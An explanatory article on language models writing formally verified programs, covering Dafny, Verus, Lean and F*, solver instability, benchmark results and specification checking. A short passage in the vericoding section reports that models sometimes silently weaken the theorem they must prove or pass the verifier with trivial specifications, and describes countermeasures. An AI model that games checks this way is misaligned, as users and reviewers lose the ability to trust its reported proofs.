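# AI Generation of Formally Verified Software

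## What a verified program consists of and what the verifier checks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. A machine checks the proof, which covers every input the statement allows, including those nobody thought to try. Computer scientists worked out the underlying logic in the 1960s, but for decades few people used it because proofs took so much expert labour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that the proof in published projects is often three to ten times as long as the code. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Verified software has therefore mostly meant kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorisation systems,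 where mistakes are serious enough to justify the work. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write programs together with much of the proof.

A verified program has three parts. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, not how. For a single function, it usually consists of a precondition, which the caller must ensure before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof is a machine-checkable argument that the implementation meets the specification. A person, a model, or both together can write any of the three.

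### The largest element of an array

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier attached. Before tools of this kind, a full proof of correctness meant pen and paper or an interactive proof assistant, as Leino, in *Dafny* (2010), explained when presenting the language, and automatic solvers handled only lighter checks. Here is a complete Dafny method that returns the largest element of a non-empty array of integers:

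```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= best
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == best
{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= best
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == best
    decreases a.Length - i
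  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification is the header and the three lines under it. The `requires` line is the precondition that the caller must pass at least one element, since an empty array has no largest one. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions. The `forall` line means that the element at every valid position `j` (Dafny counts positions from 0) is at most `best`, the result. The `exists` line means that some element equals `best`.

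If either postcondition were removed, Dafny would accept some incorrect programs. Together, they allow only one result for each list. Debian's copy of *maximum.dfy*, an example file from Dafny's source code, includes a lemma that any two numbers meeting both conditions for the same list are equal, and Dafny proves it without help. The method also lacks a `modifies` clause, so Dafny would reject a body that wrote to the array.

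The `invariant` and `decreases` lines belong to the proof, or rather they are the part of it that an author has to supply. The compiler discards them. Everything else between the outer braces is the implementation. On the array [5, 3, 7] it runs like this:

| Point in the run | `i` | `best` | Elements examined | `a.Length - i` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| After one pass | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 | 1 |
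| After two passes | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 | 0 |

In every row, `best` is the largest of the elements examined so far. When `i` reaches 3, the loop condition fails and the method returns 7.

Dafny verifies the method without running it. It must prove the result for arrays of every length and content at once, and the loop is the hard part because the number of passes isn't known in advance.

### How the verifier reasons about it

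Hoare introduced the notation for such claims in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). A Hoare triple consists of a precondition P, a program Q and a postcondition R, and it means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare wrote it P{Q}R, but most later authors write {P} Q {R}. In the example, P is the `requires` line, Q is the body, and R is the two `ensures` lines together.

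Hoare then gave a rule for each kind of statement. For an assignment `x := f`, R is true afterwards if R with x replaced by f was true beforehand. For example, `i <= a.Length` is true after `i := i + 1` if `i + 1 <= a.Length` was true before it. His rule for loops depends on a loop invariant, an assertion that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. If a pass that starts with the invariant and the loop condition both true always leaves the invariant true, then the invariant is true when the loop ends, however many passes it makes, and the loop condition is false.

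A verifier turns these rules into verification conditions: logical formulas, with no program left in them, whose truth implies that the code meets its specification. Write n for `a.Length` and Inv(i, best) for the three `invariant` lines taken together. The main conditions for the example are then:

```
true at the start:   n > 0                               ⇒  Inv(1, a[0])
preserved (larger):  Inv(i, best) and i < n, a[i] > best  ⇒  Inv(i+1, a[i])
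preserved (not):     Inv(i, best) and i < n, a[i] ≤ best  ⇒  Inv(i+1, best)
enough at the end:   Inv(i, best) and i ≥ n               ⇒  both postconditions
terminates:          Inv(i, best) and i < n               ⇒  n−i ≥ 0 and n−(i+1) < n−i
```

The invariant holds at the start because the method has examined only `a[0]`, which is the largest element so far. The `if` creates two cases in the proof that each iteration preserves the invariant. If `a[i]` is larger than `best`, it is also larger than every earlier element, because none of them exceeds `best`. Since `a[i]` occurs at position i, it is the correct new value of `best`. If `a[i]` isn't larger, the old value remains correct.

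At the end the loop has stopped, so i ≥ n, while the invariant gives i ≤ n. Hence i = n, and "the elements examined so far" means the whole array. The line `1 <= i <= a.Length` looks like bookkeeping, but this last step fails without its upper bound. (The other two invariants are the postconditions with `i` in place of `a.Length`, which is how University of Scranton's *Proving Program Correctness using Dafny* (2025) obtains them for the same problem.)

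Termination needs its own condition. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes, and a program that never finishes meets any postcondition in his sense because it has no final state that could violate it. Dafny's official tutorial illustrates this with a loop whose whole body has been deleted, which runs forever while its invariants stay true after every pass. The `decreases` line rules this out by giving a quantity that must get smaller on each pass and cannot fall below zero. Here it is n − i, the number of elements left to examine, which Dafny would have inferred without the line. Dafny also adds conditions that nobody wrote down, such as that `a[i]` always refers to a position inside the array.

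An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then tries to prove the conditions. It is an automatic prover for formulas about integers, arrays and similar data. Dafny translates the method into an intermediate language called Boogie, which generates the conditions and passes them to the SMT solver Z3. Roughly speaking, Z3 negates each condition and searches for values that make the negation true. If it proves that no such values exist, the condition holds.

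The search can fail even when the condition is true. No procedure can decide every formula that contains `forall` and `exists`, and according to Dafny's documentation, the solver sometimes times out or gives up. A proof that once passed may fail after a small edit elsewhere in the file, because the solver makes arbitrary choices that depend on things like names and ordering. A rejection therefore means either that the code is wrong or that the author has given the solver too little help.

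Dafny checks each method separately. When it checks code that calls `Largest`, it verifies that the call satisfies the precondition and then assumes the postconditions, without using the body of `Largest`. This keeps each verification problem small. It also lets another author, human or model, replace the body without breaking the callers' proofs, as long as the new body meets the same specification.

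### Proof assistants and the kernel

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, in which the author builds the proof instead of leaving most of it to a solver. The author usually does this with tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction on this list" that the assistant expands into individual logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic.

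Dafny and Lean also differ in layout. Dafny interleaves the proof with the code, whereas in Lean the implementation is a definition and its correctness is a separate theorem (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*). In Lean, the example would become a function on lists and a theorem about that function. If the function were recursive, the proof would use induction on the list, and the induction hypothesis would replace Dafny's invariant.

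This is usually more work, but it leaves a smaller trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. A faulty tactic in Lean can waste the author's time, but it shouldn't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produced. Dafny has no equivalent check, so if Z3 wrongly concludes that no counterexample exists, Dafny accepts the program. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified algorithms, cites research documenting bugs in solvers of this type.

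*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) reports that, besides bugs in solvers, researchers have found soundness bugs, which let a wrong result through, in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan rebuilt both tools inside a proof assistant for a subset of the language with loops, arrays and recursive method calls. Their compiler preserves proven properties down to machine code, and they ran it on 18 small programs.

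Gladshtein and Leino (2026), in *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, verify a different component, the generator for B3, a new language designed with two decades of experience of Boogie. They prove that the conditions it produces imply correctness. The translations into B3 and out to the solver remain unproved, and the proof is written in Dafny, so it depends on Dafny's existing tools. *AlgoVeri* argues that solver-based systems structurally cannot match the trust that a kernel gives. That seems right for Dafny as people use it today, though the work of Nezamabadi and colleagues suggests that much of the gap comes from how the tools were built rather than from the language.

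### What acceptance guarantees, and how it differs from passing tests

If the trusted base is sound and Dafny accepts `Largest`, then for every non-empty array the method finishes, never reads outside the array, and returns a value that satisfies both postconditions. Dafny would reject any caller that could pass an empty array.

Verification guarantees only what the specification states. A method that compared every element with every other would take time proportional to n² and still verify, because the postconditions don't limit running time. Dafny also can't check whether the specification matches what the user wanted. If the person who asked for the program meant the largest absolute value, the method is wrong even though the proof is valid. Dafny doesn't check plain-language descriptions either. A comment at the top of *maximum.dfy* calls its two postconditions "preconditions", and the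 file still verifies.

Gladshtein and Leino point out that a verifier examines the source program, not the compiled machine code, the hardware, or the physical conditions in which the hardware operates. For example, Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, unlike machine integers. In 1969, Hoare distinguished three ways a computer might handle a sum too large to represent, and warned that a proof that assumes one of them may not hold on a machine that uses another.

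A test runs the compiled program on a real machine, which a proof doesn't do, but it covers only one input at a time. A method that returned the last element of the array would pass a test on [5, 3, 7]. One that started with `best := 0` and looped over all the elements would pass every test that used positive numbers but return 0 for [-4, -2], a value that isn't in the array. Dafny would reject that version before any test ran, because it couldn't prove that the `exists` invariant holds when the loop starts.

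Exhaustive testing is impractical even for tiny inputs. There are 2⁹⁶ different arrays of three 32-bit integers, about 8 × 10²⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years. Testing only a sample can miss serious bugs, and Bursuc and colleagues cite a security flaw in the Bash command shell that went undiscovered for 25 years.

Tests are still useful after a proof because they can expose a bad specification. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran model-written Dafny programs against a public collection of test cases after the verifier had accepted them. The model also writes the specification in their setup, so it can satisfy the verifier with a trivial one.

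### Vericoding and the unreliable author

Bursuc and colleagues use the word *vericoding* for generating code and its correctness proof from a formal specification. They set it against vibe coding, in which a model writes a program from a plain-language request and nobody proves anything. Two neighbouring tasks are easy to confuse with it:

| Task | What the model receives | What the model writes |
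|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | A plain-language request | Implementation |
| Verifying existing code | Specification and implementation | Proof |
| Vericoding | Specification | Implementation and proof |
| Plain language to verified code | A plain-language request | Specification, implementation and proof |

For `Largest`, a vericoding task would consist of the header with its `requires` and `ensures` lines and an empty body. The model could write a loop that scans from the right, use recursion, or rewrite the loop partway through the work if another version is easier to prove. Someone verifying existing code must instead prove whatever loop is already there. Sometimes existing code has no specification, and the model has to write that too. In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, an early model, on writing specifications for existing code, writing code from given specifications,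 and writing both from plain language. When the model starts from plain language alone, a proof shows only that the program matches the model's interpretation of the request.

Language models quickly produce a great deal of plausible text, and the wrong parts read much like the right ones. Most writing therefore needs a human reviewer to find the errors, but a proof mostly doesn't, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote it and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Tan adds that the checker's result is automatic and binary, so a model can read the error and try again without human supervision.

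In early 2026, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote a proof, about 7,800 lines long, that one stage of a compiler was correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that this took around four days, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The researcher in charge wrote none of the proof, gave the agent plain-language hints when it got stuck, and sometimes left it running unattended for hours.

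A model can safely submit many programs to a sound checker with a complete specification, because the chance that a wrong one is accepted stays at zero. With weak tests or an incomplete specification, that chance rises with every submission. The model may also try to change the specification. According to the account of the compiler proof, models sometimes silently weaken the theorem they are supposed to prove. Bursuc and colleagues therefore stop the model from editing the specification and scan its answers for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof.

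## Choosing a verification language for a model to write in

The language determines how much of the proof a model has to write and how much a tool finds for it. Dafny, Verus, F* and SPARK are auto-active verifiers, in which an SMT solver completes the proof from the author's annotations. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants.

Verus adds specifications and proofs to Rust, a language for fast low-level software. F* is a functional language that Tan describes as combining expressive types, SMT solving and tactics. Pulse, a language inside F*, handles programs that change memory or run concurrently. SPARK is a subset of Ada for safety-critical software.

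| Language | What the model writes besides the program | What the tools find | What a failure shows | What the code becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Invariants, some assertions and lemmas | Most arithmetic, array and case reasoning | The line and the condition left unproved | C#, Java, Go, JavaScript or Python |
| Verus | The same, plus conversions between machine and mathematical integers | Much the same | Rust syntax and type errors, then unproved conditions | Ordinary Rust |
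| F* with Pulse | Lemmas, conditions inside types, and which memory each function may use | Much the same, with tactics as a fallback | The location and the condition left unproved | OCaml, or C from Pulse |
| SPARK | Invariants and assertions | Much the same, using several solvers | The unproved check, sometimes with a counterexample | Native code, through an Ada compiler |
| Lean | A theorem's proof, usually as tactics | Whatever its tactics can close | The remaining goal and every fact available | C, then native code |
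| Rocq | The same | Whatever its tactics can close | The same | OCaml or Haskell |
| Isabelle | The same, often in a more readable structured style | More, through Sledgehammer, which calls outside provers | The same | Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala |

Lean's feedback is the most detailed. A model can see exactly what remains to be proved, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a bridge that lets agents query this proof state directly. A Dafny error shows which condition failed but not what reasoning is missing.

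The languages also differ in how much public text a model could have learned from. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers counted more than 270,000 formalised theorems, though these are mathematics rather than software. Rocq and Isabelle have large libraries too. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) reports that a Microsoft Research group assembled more than a million lines of F* and Pulse. Verus is newer and has less public code. Dafny has a modest public corpus, and much SPARK code belongs to aerospace and defence firms that don't publish it.

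### The largest element in Verus and in Lean

The Verus version of `Largest` is close to the Dafny one:

```rust
fn largest(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (best: i32)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|j: int| 0 <= j < a.len() ==> a[j] <= best,
        exists|j: int| 0 <= j < a.len() && a[j] == best,
{
    let mut best = a[0];
    let mut i: usize = 1;
    while i < a.len()
        invariant
            1 <= i <= a.len(),
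            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= best,
            exists|j: int| 0 <= j < i && a[j] == best,
        decreases a.len() - i,
    {
        if a[i] > best { best = a[i]; }
        i = i + 1;
    }
    best
}
```

The main difference from Dafny is in the number types. In Verus, `i32` and `usize` are bounded machine integers, while `int` is a mathematical integer that exists only in specifications and proofs. Verus must therefore also prove that `i + 1` doesn't overflow, which is easy here because `i` is below the length. A function that summed the array would need another precondition or a wider type to rule out overflow. Dafny's `int` is unbounded, so the same function would need neither.

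In Lean, a natural version is a recursive function that takes the best element so far and the rest of the list, so that `largest 5 [3, 7]` gives 7:

```lean
def largest (best : Int) : List Int → Int
  | []      => best
  | x :: xs => largest (if x > best then x else best) xs

theorem largest_correct (best : Int) (xs : List Int) :
    (∀ y ∈ best :: xs, y ≤ largest best xs) ∧
    largest best xs ∈ best :: xs := by
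  induction xs generalizing best with
  | nil => simp [largest]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    simp only [largest]
    by_cases h : x > best
    · rw [if_pos h]
      have ⟨upper, found⟩ := ih x
      constructor
      · intro y hy
        rcases List.mem_cons.mp hy with rfl | hy
        · exact Int.le_trans (Int.le_of_lt h) (upper x (by simp))
        · exact upper y hy
      · exact List.mem_cons_of_mem _ found
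    · rw [if_neg h]
      have ⟨upper, found⟩ := ih best
      constructor
      · intro y hy
        rcases List.mem_cons.mp hy with rfl | hy
        · exact upper _ (by simp)
        rcases List.mem_cons.mp hy with rfl | hy
        · exact Int.le_trans (Int.not_lt.mp h) (upper _ (by simp))
        · exact upper y (List.mem_cons_of_mem _ hy)
      · rcases List.mem_cons.mp found with e | m
        · exact List.mem_cons.mpr (Or.inl e)
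        · exact List.mem_cons_of_mem _ (List.mem_cons_of_mem _ m)
```

The specification is the theorem's statement, which is as short as before. It needs no precondition because the function always receives at least one element. Everything from `induction` onwards is proof. The proof splits on whether `x` is larger than `best`, as the verification conditions did. In Dafny, Z3 found those steps automatically, but here the author has to write them and know library names such as `List.mem_cons_of_mem`. Stronger tactics can shorten the script considerably if the model knows when to use them.

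### Timeouts and unstable proofs

The solver's automation is convenient until it fails. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) follows a Verus function that computes an upper bound of an array, with a loop much like the one above. To check that one pass preserves the invariant, Verus sends the solver a query of about 6,000 lines, most of them general axioms about vectors and other standard constructs. The solver can't try a `forall` fact on every value, since there are infinitely many. Instead, it applies the fact to `k` when a term of a matching shape, such as `a[k]`, turns up in the search. Heuristics determine which facts it applies and when, so a harmless edit can break a proof.

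*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured how often harmless changes stop a solver from proving a query it could otherwise prove. The study took 17,043 queries from six verification projects and reordered their assertions, renamed their symbols or changed the solver's random seed, trying 60 variants for each kind of change with a 60-second limit. A query counted as unstable if the solver proved some variants but not consistently. With the newest solver version, 2.6% of all queries were unstable, and 5.0% in the worst project. At 2.6%, a project with 5,000 queries would have about 130 proofs that renaming a variable might break.

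Much of this instability looks fixable. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou and colleagues attribute 78% of it to facts in the query that the proof doesn't need. A later tool, *Cazamariposas*, repaired 70% of unstable queries automatically. Verus proofs also tend to be more stable than those of similar tools, according to *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025). But in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) found that slower queries are less stable. Their queries came from bug-finding tools and a solver competition, not from Dafny or Verus. If the pattern holds for those languages too, instability will be concentrated in the hardest proofs.

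Instability is particularly awkward for a model, which may take a timeout to mean that its invariant is wrong and rewrite correct code.

A tactic proof in Lean or Rocq mostly records its steps, so renaming a variable elsewhere rarely affects it, though more substantive changes still do. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) notes that a small change to a data type can break many proofs, although he found coding agents good at repairing them. He had an agent write and verify a small solver for logical formulas in Rocq. One proof file passed 7,000 lines, and he guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program.

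The solver's size also makes it harder to trust. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3. Their solver has 13,612 and produces a separately checkable proof whenever it reports success. It solved 86.7% of a held-out set of Verus queries within ten seconds. Z3 solves nearly all of them, but the comparison favors Z3 because the projects' developers wrote their proofs with it. A solver like this could remove a large part of Dafny's and Verus's trusted base without making the model write longer proofs.

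### AlgoVeri's 77 algorithms under identical contracts

Comparing success rates across languages means little if the specifications differ. *AlgoVeri* points out that the vericoding benchmark's Dafny and Verus specifications for the longest increasing subsequence of an array only require a result between 0 and the array's length, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean specification requires the correct answer.

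*AlgoVeri* (presented at ICML 2026) therefore specifies 77 textbook algorithms, including heaps, red-black trees, sorting, shortest paths and maximum flow, with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Specialists wrote and reviewed the specifications by hand. The model receives the specification and a description of the algorithm, writes the program and proof, and revises them using the verifier's error messages. After the verifier accepts an answer, a language model judges whether the answer implements the requested algorithm without cheating.

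In the table, the first figure is the percentage that the verifier accepted and the second is the percentage that also passed the judge. "10 × 15" means ten separate attempts with up to 15 rounds each.

| Model | Attempts × rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
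| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 41.6 / 30.5 | 7.8 / 6.5 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 × 15 | 21.0 / 13.5 | 7.7 / 7.0 | 12.6 / 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 × 15 | 25.3 / 18.3 | 9.5 / 9.1 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 × 15 | 32.5 / 29.9 | 13.0 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1 × 15 | 23.8 / 17.3 | 7.7 / 6.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 35.1 / 33.8 | 11.7 / 10.4 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
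| Devstral-2-123B | 1 × 15 | 9.1 / 6.1 | 8.1 / 7.3 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Devstral-2-123B | 10 × 15 | 33.8 / 18.2 | 14.3 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |

Dafny has the best results in nearly every row, usually by a wide margin. The order of Verus and Lean is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Gemini-3 Flash did three times as well in Verus as in Lean, but GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine problems in each, and GPT-OSS-120B with ten attempts did better in Lean.

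Extra repair rounds helped some models much more than others. Gemini-3 Flash's pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled from the first answer to the last repair round, and its Verus rate also kept rising. *AlgoVeri* reports no comparable climb in Lean. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds in all three languages. With the same total number of generations, it did about as well by starting over each time as by repairing.

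The errors help explain the gap. In Dafny, Gemini-3 Flash fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on invariants and assertions. In Verus, those errors persisted through all 15 rounds, because the code must satisfy both Rust's rules and Verus's. *AlgoVeri* also attributes this to the scarcity of Verus training text. In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that don't exist and often failed to apply the real ones it found.

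These figures are a poor guide to what models can do now. The models date from early 2026 or before, and they received only error messages, with no way to search a library or inspect a proof state. The Lean specifications also follow the other two languages closely instead of using Lean's usual style, which *AlgoVeri* acknowledges may make them harder. In *APAS-VERUS*, Milnes (2026) reports that he used AI to write all 121 algorithm variants from a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and verified them in Verus. He worked alongside the AI and gives no success rate per attempt, so his result isn't comparable with *AlgoVeri*'s. But it shows that a low score for a model working alone in Verus doesn't reflect a limit of the language.

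### Agents writing F* and Pulse

In about a year, F* went from unpromising to the source of some of the largest agent-written proofs. In spring 2025, Swamy's group at Microsoft Research wanted models to verify the algorithms in a standard textbook. Training models by reinforcement learning on the group's million lines of F* and Pulse had helped, but not enough, and they set the project aside. That August, *What's in a Proof?* (2025) described an agent modelled on how experts work, which used OpenAI's o3 to plan the proof and a separate component to write valid F*. The agent solved two tasks with seven and eight calls to the verifier, while a plain repair loop failed on both after 30 calls. Two tasks are too few to establish much beyond the value of separating the plan from the syntax.

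The situation then changed as general-purpose models improved. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter of F*'s online book, dates the shift to late 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 running inside coding agents. In early 2026 Swamy returned to the textbook with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave only plain-language instructions. Over about a month, agents produced more than 100,000 lines covering 52 algorithms and data structures. He estimates that a person must still review around 5,000 lines of specification, whose quality he calls highly variable.

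The work also suggests that a scarcity of training text matters less than it did. During the project, a colleague added a feature to Pulse for proving that loops terminate. No model could have seen it in training, yet after seeing a few handwritten examples, the agent added termination measures to nearly every loop. Paraskevopoulou (2026) similarly found in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* that agents can prove more when they have a closely related proof to work from.

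The F* team later applied this to TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Its agents first wrote a small verified calculator server, used that as the template for a TLS client, and then used the client as the template for a TLS server. According to *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, this took about two weeks and $3,000 of GPT-5.5 usage. The implementation is over 130,000 lines long and compiles to about 45,000 lines of C, which can exchange messages with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. The proof covers one common configuration and shows that the code follows a model of the protocol, not that the protocol is secure. The team has also used agents to write a verified garbage collector that can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0.

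Experts in F* ran all of these projects, and they don't report how often agents fail. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) describe the expert's remaining work as stating the problem, reviewing specifications and occasionally supplying a key invariant. Someone who doesn't know F* may find the last two difficult.

### Lean's tools for software

The long Lean proof above uses an older method of verifying programs in a proof assistant. Newer tools bring Lean closer to Dafny. `mvcgen` lets the author write loops and mutable variables in Lean's imperative notation, then splits a claim about the program into verification conditions, as Lean's *The mvcgen tactic* explains. The `grind` tactic tries to prove these conditions. It keeps a shared store of facts, merges terms known to be equal, and combines case analysis with arithmetic solvers, much like an SMT solver. Unlike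 Z3, it produces a proof that Lean's kernel checks.

Velvet is a Dafny-style verifier built as a Lean library. Its annotated programs look much like Dafny's, but its developers have proved in Lean that the conditions it generates imply correctness. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example method that tests whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. Velvet generates 15 conditions for this method and proves 14 of them automatically. The remaining condition is that a number above 1 is prime if it has no divisor between 2 and its square root, which a person or model can prove as an ordinary Lean theorem.

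Feng and colleagues also compared the two styles. They gave GPT-5.2 the same specifications for 50 programming problems, with a budget of $5 per problem. Their Velvet pipeline, which also tests candidate invariants on random inputs, fully proved 28, while the same model writing plain Lean proved 17. The team had used 15 of the problems during development, and on the other 35 the gap was smaller, at 23 to 16. Since the pipeline differed in more than the language, the result supports the whole method rather than Velvet alone.

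Critics have long objected that generating verification conditions inside a proof assistant doesn't scale, and Lean's developers concede in their talk that it hadn't in either Rocq or Lean. Every step of the program must become a step the kernel can check, and a tool that rebuilds large expressions each time slows down sharply as programs grow. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a program that repeats two assignments n times. With Lean's standard tactic framework, the proof time grew faster than linearly in n. Branches can be worse, because `mvcgen` follows each one separately by default, which Lean's *Std.Tactic.Do.Syntax* warns can make the number of conditions grow exponentially. Twenty `if` statements in a row could produce about a million paths, though an option avoids this.

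The developers responded with SymM, a new framework that shares repeated expressions and reuses work between conditions. On Erbsen's challenge, its running time grew in proportion to n up to 1,000. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, but after moving to SymM it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. These results are preliminary and come from Lean's own team. They largely resolve the objection for small programs, but large systems remain the more important test. The developers have chosen the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation for that test.

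### Which language for which purpose

Dafny is the best default for self-contained algorithms and application logic because its annotations are short and models succeed in it most often. Verus is the natural choice for new Rust code where speed and memory use matter, provided the model has enough attempts to get the syntax right. F* with Pulse suits protocols and memory-managing code that must end up as C. It has the strongest record of large agent-written projects, but the user needs someone who can read it. SPARK makes most sense for a team that already works in Ada.

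Lean is the better choice when the proof needs real mathematics or when trusting an SMT solver is unacceptable. Velvet is a more promising starting point than plain Lean for programs with loops. Rocq and Isabelle are mainly worth choosing to extend something already verified in them, such as seL4, whose proofs are in Isabelle. The traditional argument against all three proof assistants was that long proofs are laborious to write. That argument weakens as models take over the work, so Dafny may not remain the default.

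## Writing the specification and checking that it says what was meant

In each of these languages, the program and the specification are formal, but the user's request is usually informal. It may be one ambiguous sentence or an idea the user never wrote down. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, therefore states that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user meant.

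A request to remove the duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has a precise specification and a program that provably meets it, and only the user can choose between them. Larger programs involve many such choices. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose firm sells verification, give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything, its author must decide whether items leave in the order they arrived, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations are atomic.

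Although no check can prove that a specification matches the user's intent, several can show that it doesn't.

### Specifications that accept too much or too little

A specification can accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. For `Largest` with the input [5, 3, 7], the only right output is 7. The two postconditions treat some possible outputs as follows:

| Output | No element exceeds it | It occurs in the array |
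|---|---|---|
| 7 | true | true |
| 100 | true | false |
| 5 | false | true |
| 6 | false | false |

Only 7 satisfies both clauses. Without the clause that the result occurs in the array, 100 and every other number above 7 also pass. Without the clause that no element exceeds the result, 5 and 3 also pass, and Dafny would accept a method that just returned `a[0]`.

Writing `a[j] < best` instead of `a[j] <= best` causes the opposite error. The postcondition then rejects 7, because 7 isn't less than itself. Together with the other clause, it rejects every output, so no implementation can meet it. People usually notice such an error because the proof never succeeds, though a model may waste many attempts first. A postcondition that is too weak is harder to notice this way, since it makes the proof easier.

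Preconditions that are too strict go unnoticed because they don't cause verification to fail. Requiring a sorted array, for example, would make `Largest` easier to prove but exclude inputs such as [5, 3, 7]. Dropping `a.Length > 0` would be noticed because the method could no longer be verified.

Research papers differ in what they mean by a "sound" or "complete" specification. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a sound specification rejects every wrong output. In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a sound specification accepts every correct program, and a complete one rejects every wrong output.

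### Running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs

The easiest check, which doesn't require a program, is to evaluate the postcondition on inputs for which someone already knows correct and incorrect outputs. The postcondition is too strong if it rejects a correct output and too weak if it accepts an incorrect one.

Specifications contain the quantifiers `forall` and `exists`, which a computer can't normally execute. But when the variable ranges over a bounded interval, a tool can replace the quantifier with a loop. For [5, 3, 7], the `forall` line of `Largest` becomes a loop over three positions.

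Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that does this for Verus. They used it on their own benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, which has a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. Post2Exe converted 854 of the postconditions, and 60 of those accepted at least one wrong output. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or -1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition for that problem accepted the wrong output [-9, -8].

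Post2Exe can't convert quantifiers that range over all integers or over sequences. Such quantifiers are more common in hard problems. The tool failed on 5.3% of the easy problems and 18.0% of the hard problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site. The check therefore covers a smaller share of the hard problems, where mistakes are probably most likely.

Wrong outputs matter as much as right ones when testing a specification. Agarwal and colleagues took their wrong outputs from Codeforces, a competition site where contestants submit "hacks", inputs designed to break each other's programs. When a hack succeeds, the broken program's output is a realistic wrong answer. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications passed on 77% of problems when tested with only valid inputs and right outputs, but on 58% when invalid inputs and wrong outputs were added.

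### Making wrong outputs by mutation

Someone without a supply of wrong outputs can create them by mutation, which means making small deliberate changes. Xie and colleagues mutated numerical outputs in ways such as adding or subtracting 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, reversing the sign, and doubling the number. They also mutated programs by introducing a bug, such as a reversed comparison, and recorded the inputs on which the program's output changed.

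The two kinds of mutation catch different errors. Suppose the `forall` clause is missing from `Largest` and the input is [50, 30, 70]. None of those fixed changes turns 70 into 50 or 30, so every mutated output fails the remaining clause, which requires the result to be in the array, and the specification appears correct. A program with its comparison reversed returns 30, which satisfies that clause, and accepting this wrong answer exposes the missing one.

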